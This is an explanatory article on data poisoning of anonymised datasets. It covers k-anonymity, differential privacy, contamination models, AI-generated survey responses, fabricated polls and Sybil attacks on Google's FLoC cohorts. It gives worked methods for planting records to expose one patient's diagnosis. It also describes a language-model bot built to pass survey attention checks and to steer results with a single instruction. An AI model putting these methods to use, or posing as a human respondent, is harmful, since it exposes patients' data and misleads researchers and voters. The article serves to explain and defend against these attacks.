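# Data poisoning and the reliability of anonymised datasets and data mining

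## Anonymised datasets, data mining and planted records

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of records in a dataset that other people will publish, analyse or use to train a model. An anonymised dataset is one whose holder has removed or blurred the details that tie each record to a named person, so that outsiders can work with the rest. Hospitals, census offices and companies share data in this form, sometimes because the law requires it. The work outsiders then do on the data is called data mining, which is a loose term. *Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing*, a survey of the field by Fung, Wang and colleagues (2010), uses it for anything from counting the men with diabetes to a sophisticated cluster analysis.

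A planted record is one that someone has inserted or altered on purpose to change what a release shows or reveals. The release is the finished product, which can be a table, a graph, a single statistic, a synthetic dataset or a trained model. Planted records are a nuisance in any dataset, but anonymisation makes them harder to deal with, because the details a data holder removes to protect patients are largely the ones an analyst would need to check that a patient exists.

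### One hospital table, from admission to analysis

Fung and colleagues work with a table of seven hospital patients. The left column lists the details the hospital recorded, without names, and the middle column lists what it releases instead of those details. The hospital releases each patient's disease unchanged.

| Recorded job, sex, age | Released job, sex, age | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, male, 35 | Professional, male, 35–39 | Hepatitis |
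| Engineer, male, 38 | Professional, male, 35–39 | Hepatitis |
| Lawyer, male, 38 | Professional, male, 35–39 | HIV |
| Writer, female, 30 | Artist, female, 30–34 | Flu |
| Writer, female, 30 | Artist, female, 30–34 | HIV |
| Dancer, female, 30 | Artist, female, 30–34 | HIV |
| Dancer, female, 30 | Artist, female, 30–34 | HIV |

The hospital collects the data at the admissions desk, where a person can create false records by giving an invented job and age or by registering several times under different names. Once the records are in the hospital's database, a member of staff, or an intruder with a staff password, can change them or add more. The hospital then anonymises the table and sends it to a medical centre, and anyone who handles the copy on its way to the analyst can also tamper with it.

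Nobody along this route is well placed to notice. The hospital may have no interest in the analysis. In an example from the same survey, Californian hospitals publish patient records without knowing who will use them or how. The analyst cares about the result but sees only "Professional, male, 35–39" and cannot contact the lawyer to check the record.

The hospital could not safely release the left column, even without the names, because anyone who knows that Doug is a 38-year-old lawyer and was a patient can tell that he has HIV. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, identified Governor William Weld of Massachusetts in the same way. The body that bought health insurance for the state's employees had shared supposedly anonymous records on about 135,000 of them and their families. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for twenty dollars. Six people on the list had his birth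 date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his postcode. Attributes like these, which can identify a person in combination, are called quasi-identifiers. The value the intruder wants to learn, here the disease, is called the sensitive attribute.

### Protection by grouping records

Sweeney's remedy, first developed with Pierangela Samarati, was to make every patient look like several others. Records that share the same combination of quasi-identifier values form an equivalence class, and a release satisfies k-anonymity if every class contains at least k records. The holder achieves this by generalisation, which replaces a value with a broader one (lawyer becomes professional), and by suppression, which blanks out a value or drops a record. The hospital's release has a class of three men and a class of four women, so it is 3-anonymous. An intruder looking for Doug finds three candidate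 rows and has a one in three chance of picking his.

Doug's row is now ambiguous, but a table can still reveal a person's disease when nobody can tell which row is theirs. Three of the four women have HIV, so anyone who knows that a particular 30-year-old woman writer was a patient can infer a 75% chance that she has it. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues estimated how often everyone in a class would have the same condition. With 60,000 records in classes of five, and three possible conditions unrelated to the quasi-identifiers, this would happen in about one class in 81, exposing some 740 people.

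Their answer, l-diversity, requires every equivalence class to hold at least l "well-represented" sensitive values. On the simplest reading, this means l different values, and the hospital's release passes with l = 2 despite the 75%. A stricter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. It requires −Σ p(s) log p(s) to be at least log l in every class, where p(s) is the share of the class with value s. The entropy for the four women's class is only about log 1.8, so the release fails this version at l = 2.

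Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, found a weakness in l-diversity as well. If 1% of 10,000 virus tests are positive, a class that is half positive and half negative is as diverse as two values allow, yet it raises the apparent risk of everyone in it from 1% to 50%. A class with 49 positives and one negative also has the same diversity as a class with one positive and 49 negatives. t-closeness therefore requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute in each class to be within a threshold t of its distribution in the whole table. The distance used is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, so a salary of 3,000 counts as closer to 4,000 than to 11,000.

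Each tightening of the privacy requirement reduces the utility of the release, which is how close results computed from it come to results from the true data. For example, a researcher may want to know how disease varies with age and occupation, but t-closeness with a small t removes that variation from the table.

All of these rules use the number of rows as a measure of the number of people. Sweeney explicitly assumes that each row belongs to one person and that no two rows belong to the same person. Genuine hospital data can violate this assumption. Fung and colleagues observe that if every patient has at least three diseases and a separate row for each, k rows cover at most k/3 patients. A planted record can violate the assumption more thoroughly, because it may not correspond to any real patient.

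### Protection by random noise

Anonymising tables by grouping records can also fail when someone compares two tables that include the same person. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, imagine a woman, Marcia, who appears in a state employer's table and a credit adviser's table, both 4-anonymous. Only one credit score, 613, appears in her group in both tables, so it must be hers.

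Differential privacy takes a different route. It sets a limit on how much any one person's record can affect the output, whatever an intruder already knows. The holder computes the release by a procedure M that includes some randomness. Let D and D′ be two tables that differ in one person's record, and S any set of possible outputs. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

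Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The bound works in both directions because D and D′ can swap places. Doug's presence in the table changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11 when ε = 0.1, and at most 2.72 when ε = 1. Smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data. A common relaxation adds a very small δ to the right-hand side as a margin of error. Marcia's problem becomes manageable because the privacy losses add, so two releases with ε₁ and ε₂ are together (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private.

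The usual way to meet the bound for a numerical answer is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. The holder first works out the most one record could change the answer. For the mean of 10,000 ages between 0 and 100, that is 100/10,000, or 0.01 years. Dividing this by ε gives the scale of the noise. At ε = 0.5, Fioretto and colleagues calculate, the published mean lies within about 0.06 years of the true one 95% of the time. One person can change a count by 1, so at the same ε the expected error is 2, which is negligible for a count of 5,000 patients but large for the hospital's count of four HIV cases.

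This is the central model, in which patients trust the hospital with their raw records. In local differential privacy, each participant randomises their own answer before sending it. The classic scheme, randomised response, dates from 1965. A respondent asked a sensitive yes-or-no question flips a coin. On tails she answers truthfully; on heads she flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. A person whose true answer is yes therefore sends yes three times in four, and a person whose true answer is no sends yes one time in four. This ratio of three gives ε = ln 3, about 1.1. One yes proves little about the sender, but the total over many senders still allows a good estimate of the true proportion. The result is noisier than a trusted hospital could produce at the same ε. The scheme also makes planted records hard to spot, because a participant who ignores the coins and always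 sends yes looks like any other participant.

Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have adopted differential privacy, although NIST, the US standards agency, says a lack of standards can make it harder to use well. The inequality that defines differential privacy holds for every pair of neighbouring tables, including tables full of planted records, so false data do not weaken the bound on what the output reveals about Doug. But the definition does not guarantee that the published answer is anywhere near the truth.

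### What an attacker may want

Some attackers want to make a model's results generally unreliable. NIST (2025) classes this under "availability" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because a model that is generally wrong is useless. In an early demonstration against spam filters, researchers added long runs of words from legitimate mail to the spam that the filter learned from, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. Ordinary monitoring of a model's accuracy tends to reveal damage this broad.

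A more careful attacker changes one chosen result and leaves the rest alone, which in NIST's terms violates "integrity". In hospital data, the attacker might invent a few dozen hepatitis patients in one district, which could redirect a vaccination budget while barely changing the national figures. In image recognition, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, and the trained classifier gave the attacker's label to any picture with the patch. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect these attacks because most results remain correct.

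Planted records can also expose other people's data. NIST links poisoning to spoiled and steered results, and treats privacy attacks mainly as queries to a finished model, such as membership inference, which means deciding whether a given person's record was in the original data. The seven-patient table shows how the two are connected. Machanavajjhala and colleagues allow for an intruder who knows some rows completely, perhaps because one is her own, and can therefore rule them out as the victim's. If she planted both engineers, the release still passes as 3-anonymous, but she can strike out the two hepatitis rows and learn that Doug has HIV. Machanavajjhala and colleagues rate this kind of knowledge as less damaging than knowing that the victim does not have some disease, since each known row removes only one candidate. That rating is fair for an intruder who happens to know a row or two,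 but much less so for one who can plant rows herself.

### Random error and chosen error

Hospital data contain many unintentional mistakes, and statisticians have good ways to handle them. Suppose five patients stay 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 days, so the mean is 4. If a clerk miscounts four of the stays by a day and records 3, 2, 4, 6 and 5, the mean is still 4. The errors cancel exactly here by luck, but independent errors that don't favour either direction tend to cancel, and the error left in the mean shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of records. If a typical error is one day, the mean of five stays is off by about 0.45 days and the mean of 500 by about 0.045.

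Even if the clerk records every value correctly, an attacker can change the 6 to 56, which raises the mean from 4 to 14. The other four values sum to 14, so the attacker can produce any mean m by replacing the 6 with 5m − 14. As Kamath (2024) points out in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, altering a single value can make the error in the mean as large as the attacker likes.

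Collecting more records does not help if the share of planted records stays the same. If someone adds 50 days to each of 100 stays in a dataset of 500 patients, the mean is again 10 days too high. In general, if an attacker shifts a share η of the values by b, the mean moves by ηb, regardless of the number of records. An auditor might query a stay of 56 days, but adding two days to one stay in five would probably escape attention. That smaller change still shifts the mean by 0.4 days, about nine times the random error that remains at 500 patients.

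Unintentional errors can also skew data in one direction, as a miscalibrated scale does, and averaging does not remove that skew either. Unlike planted records, these errors are not meant to produce a particular result.

### The contamination model

Statisticians describe all this with a model in which a share η of the records, the contamination rate, is arbitrary and the rest come from the true distribution. The analyst does not know which records are which. In the version that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the data come from the mixture

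(1 − η)D + ηE,

where D is the true distribution and E is any distribution the attacker prefers. Huber's attacker can only add records. The strong contamination model grants more power: the attacker inspects n honest records and replaces any ηn of them with values of his own, so that he removes inconvenient records as well as adding useful ones. Neither version requires malice. Typing errors count towards η just as fraud does, and an estimate that survives the worst choice of bad records will also survive careless ones.

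Under this model, for data from a normal distribution with known variance 1 and η below one third, Kamath gives the error of the median as at most of the order of 1/√n + η. Increasing n shrinks the first term but not the second, so more data cannot remove the error caused by contamination. No other estimator can improve on that order. Estimators also differ in their breakdown point, the smallest contamination rate at which an attacker can push them arbitrarily far from the truth. An attacker can do this to the mean with a single record.

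*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) classifies attackers by whether they can add records, remove them or do both, and by whether they see the honest data first. Someone who registers false patients in January chooses the planted records before most of the year's genuine ones exist, which theorists call oblivious contamination. An employee who edits the finished file the night before release can adapt the planted records to its contents. Suppose an attacker can replace one of the five stays in the earlier example with a stay of zero days. If he picks a row blindly, he removes a stay of 4 days on average, and the mean falls to 3.2. If he has seen the file, he can remove the 6-day stay and lower the mean to 2.8.

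Researchers are still studying how much of that advantage survives in general. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) reports sharp separations between oblivious and adaptive contamination for testing a hypothesis about a mean. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) has the opposite emphasis in its title, and *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) aims to show that the two are essentially equal in strength for deciding which of two distributions produced the data. Kamath, in a September 2025 revision, places the question at the frontier of research. A data holder who cannot rule out that someone read the file before altering it should assume an adaptive attacker, who can do anything an oblivious one can.

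## Estimating who could plant records and how many

The contamination model takes η as given, so a data holder using it has to supply a value. Estimating how many false records an attacker has the resources to submit and could get accepted gives an upper limit. Counting the false records found in similar data gives a typical figure for data with no particular attacker. The two estimates can differ widely, and much of the dispute over AI-written survey answers comes from confusing them.

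### What limits the number of false records

Suppose a dataset has n genuine records, one false record costs c, and the attacker has a budget B. Each route into the data also has some limit L on how many false records get through, however much the attacker spends. The attacker can then plant

m = min(B/c, L)

records, and η = m/(n + m). If a clinic has 500 genuine patients, and an attacker with $1,000 pays $20 per false registration but can only get 40 past the front desk, then m is 40 and η is 7.4%.

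| Entry point | Cost of one false record | What limits the number | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up | Seconds of computer time | Only the checks the holder adds | The link |
| Paid survey | A few cents, which the payment more than covers | Accounts, and the chance of a place in the survey | Almost nothing, since the questions appear on screen |
| Merged third-party file | Almost nothing, since one invented file holds any number | Vetting of the supplier | What a genuine file looks like |
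| Scraped web text | The cost of publishing a page | Which sites the scraper collects | Which sites the scraper collects |
| Insider | Almost nothing | Access rights and edit logs | Usually knows the data already |

The attacker's knowledge isn't in the formula, but it affects how much damage each record does.

Open sign-up does the least to limit how many records someone can plant. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that opened in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them. If 60 were genuine, η was about 97%. With the same 60 genuine responses, 60 false ones spread over a month would have been much easier to overlook than this sudden jump, and η would still have been 50%.

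### An AI respondent that costs five cents

Paid online surveys are a harder target, because a survey firm usually recruits from a panel, a pool of registered people who answer questions for small payments. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program to pass as a panel member. It reads the survey page, transcribes audio and describes images, then enters answers with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests, generates the answers. For each survey, the model is given an invented person's age, race, education, income, state and party, and it keeps its earlier answers in memory so that later ones agree with them. The program uses the same prompt of about 500 words for every survey.

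Survey firms try to catch bots and careless people with attention checks, questions that anyone reading properly will get right. Westwood tested the program on 20 of these checks, with 300 invented people for each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. It was less convincing on state capitals, getting 74.8% right, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical respondent.

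To save time, Westwood generated the test answers directly from the language model, without the slower part that imitates a person at a keyboard. The results therefore show that the answers look human, but not that the program could keep accounts on a commercial panel.

One extra instruction to favour a party was enough to steer the answers. On a question about the 2028 presidential election, the Republican share rose from 38.3% to 97.3% with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with a pro-Democratic one. The invented people's party affiliations barely changed, so a pollster who checked the sample's party balance would have seen nothing odd.

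Each response cost about $0.05, compared with a typical payment of $1.50. The cost may be even lower. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran small, freely available models through a test survey 600 times in about three hours on one machine, and the models passed every attention check embedded in its question pages. An attacker who profits from each false record has no real budget constraint, so B/c drops out of the formula and only L limits η.

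Westwood then asked how many false responses would have mattered in seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. Between 10 and 52 (η of about 0.6% to 3% in a poll of average size) would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 (about 3% to 6%) would have put the new leader outside the margin of error. These numbers are small because the race was close. If one candidate leads by 30 respondents, 31 false supporters of the other candidate reverse the lead, whereas reversing a ten-point lead in a poll of average size would take about 160.

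Westwood acknowledges that getting 52 fake respondents into one poll is harder than writing their answers, because the attacker needs accounts and the panel has to select them. The survey platform Prolific had about 102,000 active US workers in 2026. If a pollster drew 1,600 of them at random, an attacker would need to control roughly 3,300 accounts to expect 52 places. If the places went to whoever responded first, 52 fast accounts might be enough. Westwood thinks polls that recruit by postal address are probably immune.

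### What researchers have found in real surveys

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the alarm conflates three things: a person using a chatbot to help with some answers, a program completing a survey after someone hands it the link, and a program operating undetected inside a panel for months with its own account history. They say Westwood demonstrated the second, but nobody has shown the third, which is the one that would threaten the polls. Westwood's program did not face the checks that panels such as Prolific use, which include checking devices, following each account's behaviour over time and looking for groups of accounts that act alike.

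This is a good objection to treating Westwood's result as a measurement, but it does not show that the attack would fail. Their complaint that Westwood withholds the code is overstated. According to the paper, only the scripts that submit answers are unavailable, though a critic would want those scripts to test the attack on a live survey. PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. Rothschild used to advise Prolific, and a co-author, Andrew Gordon, works there.

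Gordon also led the main attempt to count AI respondents, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), posted in April. His team recruited 5,200 people under 13 conditions from 10 platforms, and looked for AI agents using an automated check of each respondent's software environment and six behavioural signs. They flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and 1% or less on every other platform. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of AI agents, because their quality was poor, whereas chatbots that the team ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

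Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the study's authors are Prolific employees and a third is a former adviser. Westwood declined to join the project, citing the firm's financial stake and outsiders' inability to test its detector. In validation, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by five known AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. That is a good result against agents that aren't trying to evade detection, but it is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who has studied it. The study's samples were also small. With about 400 people per condition, a flagged rate of 1% is four people, which could happen by chance even if the true rate were as high as 2.5%.

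Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), who did not have the backing of Gordon's employer, found more. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, they tried their detection tests on three AI agents and on humans they had verified in person, then ran surveys on seven platforms. In the preprint version, between 6% and 41% of participants failed the tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of the verified humans.

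Those failure rates are not yet estimates of η, because some humans fail too. If a test flags a share s of false records and a share f of genuine ones, the share it flags overall is p = sη + f(1 − η), so

η = (p − f)/(s − f).

With f = 2.4% and a test that catches every agent, estimates of η range from 3.7% to about 40% across the platforms. If the test misses one agent in five, they range from 4.6% to about 50%. But people who take a survey in person probably pay more attention than people at home, which would make the real f higher and η lower.

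Researchers who mistake careless people for bots can greatly overestimate the number of bots. In 2022 Webb and Tangney reported that humans had given less than 3% of the responses in their sample and blamed bots for the rest. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* notes that later papers attribute most of those poor responses to humans.

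Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched 712,930 survey submissions to the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They found AI help in 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. This 1% is not a count of planted records, because the workers were real people with real accounts. But the study suggests that the risk of refused payment would do little to limit planted records. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI.

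These figures depend mostly on the platform. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people on Prolific and about 50 on MTurk. They suspected under 10% of the Prolific participants and over 80% of the MTurk participants of using a chatbot, and saw no fully automated agents on either platform. Using an η estimated on a different platform may therefore be worse than having no estimate.

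### Working backwards from a known figure

An outside figure can sometimes set a lower bound on η. In 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published a report based on YouGov polling which claimed that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. After critics questioned the rise, YouGov re-examined its 2024 survey and found fraudulent responses, and the charity withdrew the report in March 2026 (Research Live, *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*). The British Social Attitudes survey had found no such rise. According to Pew Research Center, that survey showed the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers falling from 8% in 2018 to 6% in 2024.

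Suppose monthly attendance really stayed at 8% and fraud explains the whole rise to 12%. If every fraudulent respondent claimed to attend, then 0.12 = 0.08(1 − η) + η, and the fraudulent share η is 4.3%. If only half of them did, η is 9.5%. These respondents probably wanted the payment and had no interest in the Church of England, but their answers distort the estimate as much as deliberate poisoning would. The Bible Society itself could have done little to limit η. It told The Tablet (*Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report*) that it had no access to YouGov's fraud checks and had relied on the firm's assurances.

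### Wedgewood Polls and the merged file

A supplier can also invent the whole file. Wedgewood Polls appeared in June 2026 with a poll of a Louisiana Senate primary and later released polls of the midterm elections. The New York Times, FiftyPlusOne and other aggregators, which average many polls, included its results. On October 20 Wedgewood admitted that it had fabricated data. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026), an article for Time, reports that Wedgewood called this an "experimental project" to expose the industry's weaknesses. Median Strategies gave a similar excuse in August, after the mayor of Los Angeles publicly cited one of its invented polls, according to the Associated Press article *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*.

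The aggregators had made some checks. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, say they asked who ran Wedgewood, received two names and confirmed that one of the two had worked in polling. Wedgewood also took donations to fund polls. RealClearPolitics left Wedgewood out because it had no track record, no staff list and a website that looked like a placeholder.

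Wedgewood's fraud came to light because its Mississippi poll seemed too well timed, appearing hours after a forecaster changed its rating of the race. FiftyPlusOne asked for the raw data, found them suspiciously tidy, and paid $900 for a poll with the same questions from the same sample provider. *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business*, a Washington Post column (Clement, 2026), reports that white respondents made up 67% of Wedgewood's sample and 48% of the genuine one. Respondent numbers in the genuine file had nine or ten digits, some with dashes, while Wedgewood's all had nine digits and no dashes. Another identifier followed the order in which people finished the genuine survey but was unrelated to time in Wedgewood's file. The forger, who knew what a poll should say, did not know what the provider's file should look like.

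For someone merging files like these, the useful figure is the share of records from suppliers nobody has properly identified. According to Clement, 14% of the polls the Times tracked on national support for Congress or on competitive Senate races came from pollsters that named no staff on their websites, including Wedgewood. That share is a rough ceiling on η from anonymous suppliers. A little checking can lower it quickly. For example, one of the firms soon posted the names and photographs of five employees.

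Invented figures can spread from a merged file to web text, and then to anything that collects that text. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that Wedgewood's numbers appeared in 869 (0.6%) of 151,872 answers that AI tools and search engines had given to voters' questions. None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own site, and most cited aggregators. Attackers can also poison the text that language models train on, but here the numbers only had to get into a table that the tools looked up.

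For estimating how many records an insider could have altered, the data holder's best evidence is the edit log. If the log lists staff edits to 300 of a hospital's 20,000 records last year, planted alterations can affect at most 1.5% of the records for that year. This limit doesn't hold if the people making the edits can also change the log.

### A range for one survey

A survey might ask 1,600 American adults on Prolific which of two candidates they prefer. Its false records could come from programs that answer any survey for the money, or from someone who wants to change this survey's result.

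For the money-seekers, the low figure is zero, since the few detections outside MTurk in Gordon's study could all be false alarms. The high figure is 4%, roughly the corrected rate for the cleanest platform in Zhang's study. Using that rate assumes Prolific is one of the cleaner platforms, which fits what Xu and Malkin saw.

Suppose a deliberate attacker can control at most 50 accounts. If Prolific invites people at random from its 102,000 accounts, the attacker would get less than one place in the survey on average. If places go to whoever responds first, all 50 accounts might get in, making up 3% of the sample. The limit of 50 is a guess and the least certain number in this estimate. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the firm uses bank-grade identity checks and more than 50 pre-screening checks, which should make accounts hard to collect, but this is the company's own description.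 Westwood advises researchers to ask panels how often they recheck identities, how many surveys an account may take in a day and whether its location matches its registration. The answers would help researchers make a better estimate of the limit.

Adding the two sources gives a range for η of 0 to 7%. At 7%, 112 of the 1,600 responses are false. If one candidate leads by three points (48 responses) and all 112 false responses favour that candidate, the opponent leads among the genuine responses. Under the same assumption, a 15-point lead (240 responses) would shrink to about nine points among the genuine responses.

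## Checking a k-anonymous table or graph

In the clinic with 500 genuine patient records and 40 planted ones, η is 7.4%. If the planted records fell at random into classes of five, about one class in 7,000 would contain four planted records and one genuine one. But an attacker can choose where to place her 40 records, so she can surround ten patients of her choice with four records each.

### Counting people instead of rows

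k-anonymity counts records, but if an equivalence class has g records and s of them are planted, only g − s belong to real people. Most intruders still face g candidates, because they can't tell the planted records from the real ones. The person who planted them can, and for her the crowd is g − s.

Suppose a hospital requires k = 5, and Doug, the 38-year-old lawyer with HIV, is a patient there. The attacker knows his job, sex and age but not his diagnosis. She creates four invented patients, all male lawyers aged 38. Together with Doug's record they make five identical sets of quasi-identifiers, so the hospital has no need to generalise them and releases this class:

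| Released job, sex, age | Disease | Whose record (not released) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, male, 38 | Flu | Planted |
| Lawyer, male, 38 | Flu | Planted |
| Lawyer, male, 38 | Asthma | Planted |
| Lawyer, male, 38 | Asthma | Planted |
| Lawyer, male, 38 | HIV | Doug |

The attacker crosses out her own four records and reads Doug's diagnosis from the fifth. If the hospital had treated two other male lawyers aged 38, the class would have seven records and g − s would be 3, leaving her with three candidates.

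The attacker has to know the planted diagnoses but doesn't have to choose them. Someone who registers under a false name learns the diagnosis from the doctor, while a member of staff or the supplier of a merged file can enter whatever they like.

Choosing the diagnoses does help her get past the stricter rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that 40% of the hospital's patients have flu, 40% have asthma and 20% have HIV, and that any two diseases are equally far apart.

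| Rule | Value for the released class | Value for Doug alone |
|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity (number of records) | 5 | 1 |
| l-diversity (number of different diseases) | 3 | 1 |
| t-closeness (distance from the whole table) | 0 | 0.8 |

The class has a perfect t-closeness distance of 0 because its mix of diseases is exactly that of the whole table. This is partly luck, since the attacker didn't know that Doug had HIV. If Doug had flu instead, the class would have three flu cases and two asthma cases, and the distance would be 0.2.

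She can reduce her dependence on luck by planting more records. If s planted records have the same mix of diseases as the whole table, only the victim's record adds any distance, and the total is

(1 − p)/(s + 1),

where p is the share of the table with the victim's disease. With ten planted records (four flu, four asthma and two HIV), the distance is at most 0.073 whatever Doug has. The class would pass a fairly strict threshold of t = 0.1.

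A holder who can set an upper limit m on the number of planted records can simply require at least k + m records in every class. Each class then contains at least k real records, wherever the attacker put hers. But this greatly reduces the number of possible classes. With k = 5 and m = 40, the clinic's 540 records can form at most 12 classes, compared with 108 if the clinic ignores planted records.

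It may take less work to count only verified people towards k. The hospital could require five patients in each class who have, say, a paid bill or an earlier visit under a checked identity. The invented lawyers would then not count, and the hospital would have to group Doug with other real patients. It has to verify patients before it removes their names.

### Planted outliers and wider age bands

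Planted records can also ruin a release without exposing anyone. For example, a table of eight patients aged 30, 31, 33, 34, 36, 37, 38 and 39 must satisfy k = 2. The holder can group ages into five-year bands, ten-year bands, twenty-year bands or a single band from 0 to 99. Five-year bands are enough, with four patients in each. Then an attacker registers an invented patient aged 87.

| Method | Bands before | Bands after planting the 87-year-old |
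|---|---|---|
| Global recoding | 30–34, 35–39 | 0–99 |
| Global recoding, may drop one record | 30–34, 35–39 | 30–34, 35–39 |
| Median cuts | 30–31, 33–34, 36–37, 38–39 | 30–33, 34–36, 37–38, 39–87 |

Global recoding applies the same set of bands to the whole table. The invented patient is alone in 85–89, in 80–89 and in 80–99, so the holder has to use 0–99, which removes all information about age. A holder who can choose custom bands could keep some of that information by releasing "35 and over".

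The holder could instead suppress the 87-year-old's record. Holders usually limit how many records they suppress, since each one may be a real patient, and an attacker can exhaust this limit. If the limit is one record, a second invented patient aged 62 is enough to bring back the 0–99 band. In a table of 10,000 records with a 1% limit, the attacker needs about 100 records with unusual combinations of age, job and postcode. Real patients with unusual combinations also count towards the limit, so the holder would probably have to widen the bands before the attacker had added that many.

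Local recoding can use narrow bands in one part of the table and wide ones in another. One common version sorts the records by age and cuts them at the median, then keeps cutting each part as long as both halves would have at least k records. The planted outlier does much less damage to this method. Seven of the eight real patients still have bands that span four ages or fewer, and only the 39-year-old's band is too wide to be useful.

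The 39-year-old now shares a class with only the planted patient. The class has the two records that k requires, but g − s is 1, so the attacker can read the diagnosis. Under global recoding, the 39-year-old would have shared a class with seven other real people. Local recoding protects utility by confining the damage to a few records, but the attacker can then expose the people in those records.

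Software that keeps as much detail as possible can also be attacked without planted records. Suppose k is 2, the software can use five-year age bands or the ten-year bands that contain them, and it releases a class of two patients as 30–39. If both were under 35, it would have released 30–34, and if both were 35 or over, it would have released 35–39, so one patient must be under 35 and the other 35 or over. In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022), Aloni Cohen used this kind of reasoning to recover detail that a holder had generalised away, and called the attack downcoding. Cohen also used LinkedIn to re-identify three students in a k-anonymous dataset from the online course provider edX. Combinatorial refinement, an attack from 2025, applies similar reasoning to locally recoded clinical tables and needs no outside information about the patients. Downcoding and combinatorial refinement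 both exploit the way the holder grouped the records, whereas planted lawyers expose Doug even if the grouping reveals nothing.

### Fake users in browsing cohorts

The argument against these tables is based on calculations with invented patients. The same calculations apply to systems that put web users into groups, and researchers have built and measured parts of an attack on these systems.

FLoC was Google's proposal to replace some of the cookies that advertisers use to track people across websites. Each browser converted its user's recent browsing history into a SimHash, a string of bits that tends to be the same for similar histories. A server put users whose strings began with the same bits into one cohort, and split a cohort in two whenever both halves would have at least k users. Websites saw only the cohort's number. Google's trial, from March to July 2021, had about 33,000 cohorts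 of at least 2,000 users each.

*Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (Turati, Kubicek and colleagues, 2023) describes how to break up a cohort with Sybils, which are fake participants controlled by one party. The server receives only the hashes, so it can't distinguish a person from a bot. The attacker looks up the victim's cohort and adds Sybils whose hashes start with the same bits. Once there are enough Sybils with each value of the next bit, the server splits the cohort, leaving fewer real people in the victim's half. The attacker then repeats this. In a toy example with k = 2, two Sybils are enough to leave one real user alone with them.

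This attack would take more work at the scale of Google's trial. If a cohort had 2,048 real users, spread evenly over the remaining bits, isolating one of them would take 11 splits. Each split needs 2,000 users on each side, so the attacker would have to supply about 22,000 Sybils. That many fake hashes may be easier to produce than that many fake patients, since each hash is just a short string of bits. The victim's cohort would still have 2,000 members, but all the others would be Sybils, so any website that asked for the cohort number could use it as a personal identifier.

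Turati and colleagues measured how well an attacker could find a plausible history that produces a chosen hash, a step that makes the attack more informative. They did not try the attack on the live system. Browsing histories are private, so they used lists of films that people had watched, from the public MovieLens dataset. Their program started with 32 films and searched for a subset with the right hash. It succeeded 95% of the time for 10-bit hashes, 64% for 15 bits and 34% for 20 bits, and took an average of two to six seconds. Google's trial used 13 to 20 bits, so an attacker would fail fairly often but could try again.

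They also tested whether these histories reveal what the victim watched. When a neural network generated realistic lists of films, about 28% of the matching histories contained more than a tenth of the target's real list. This is weaker evidence of harm, because it comes from five target histories and the attacker doesn't know which of the guessed films are right. Still, about 12% of the guessed films were correct, compared with about 1% for random guesses.

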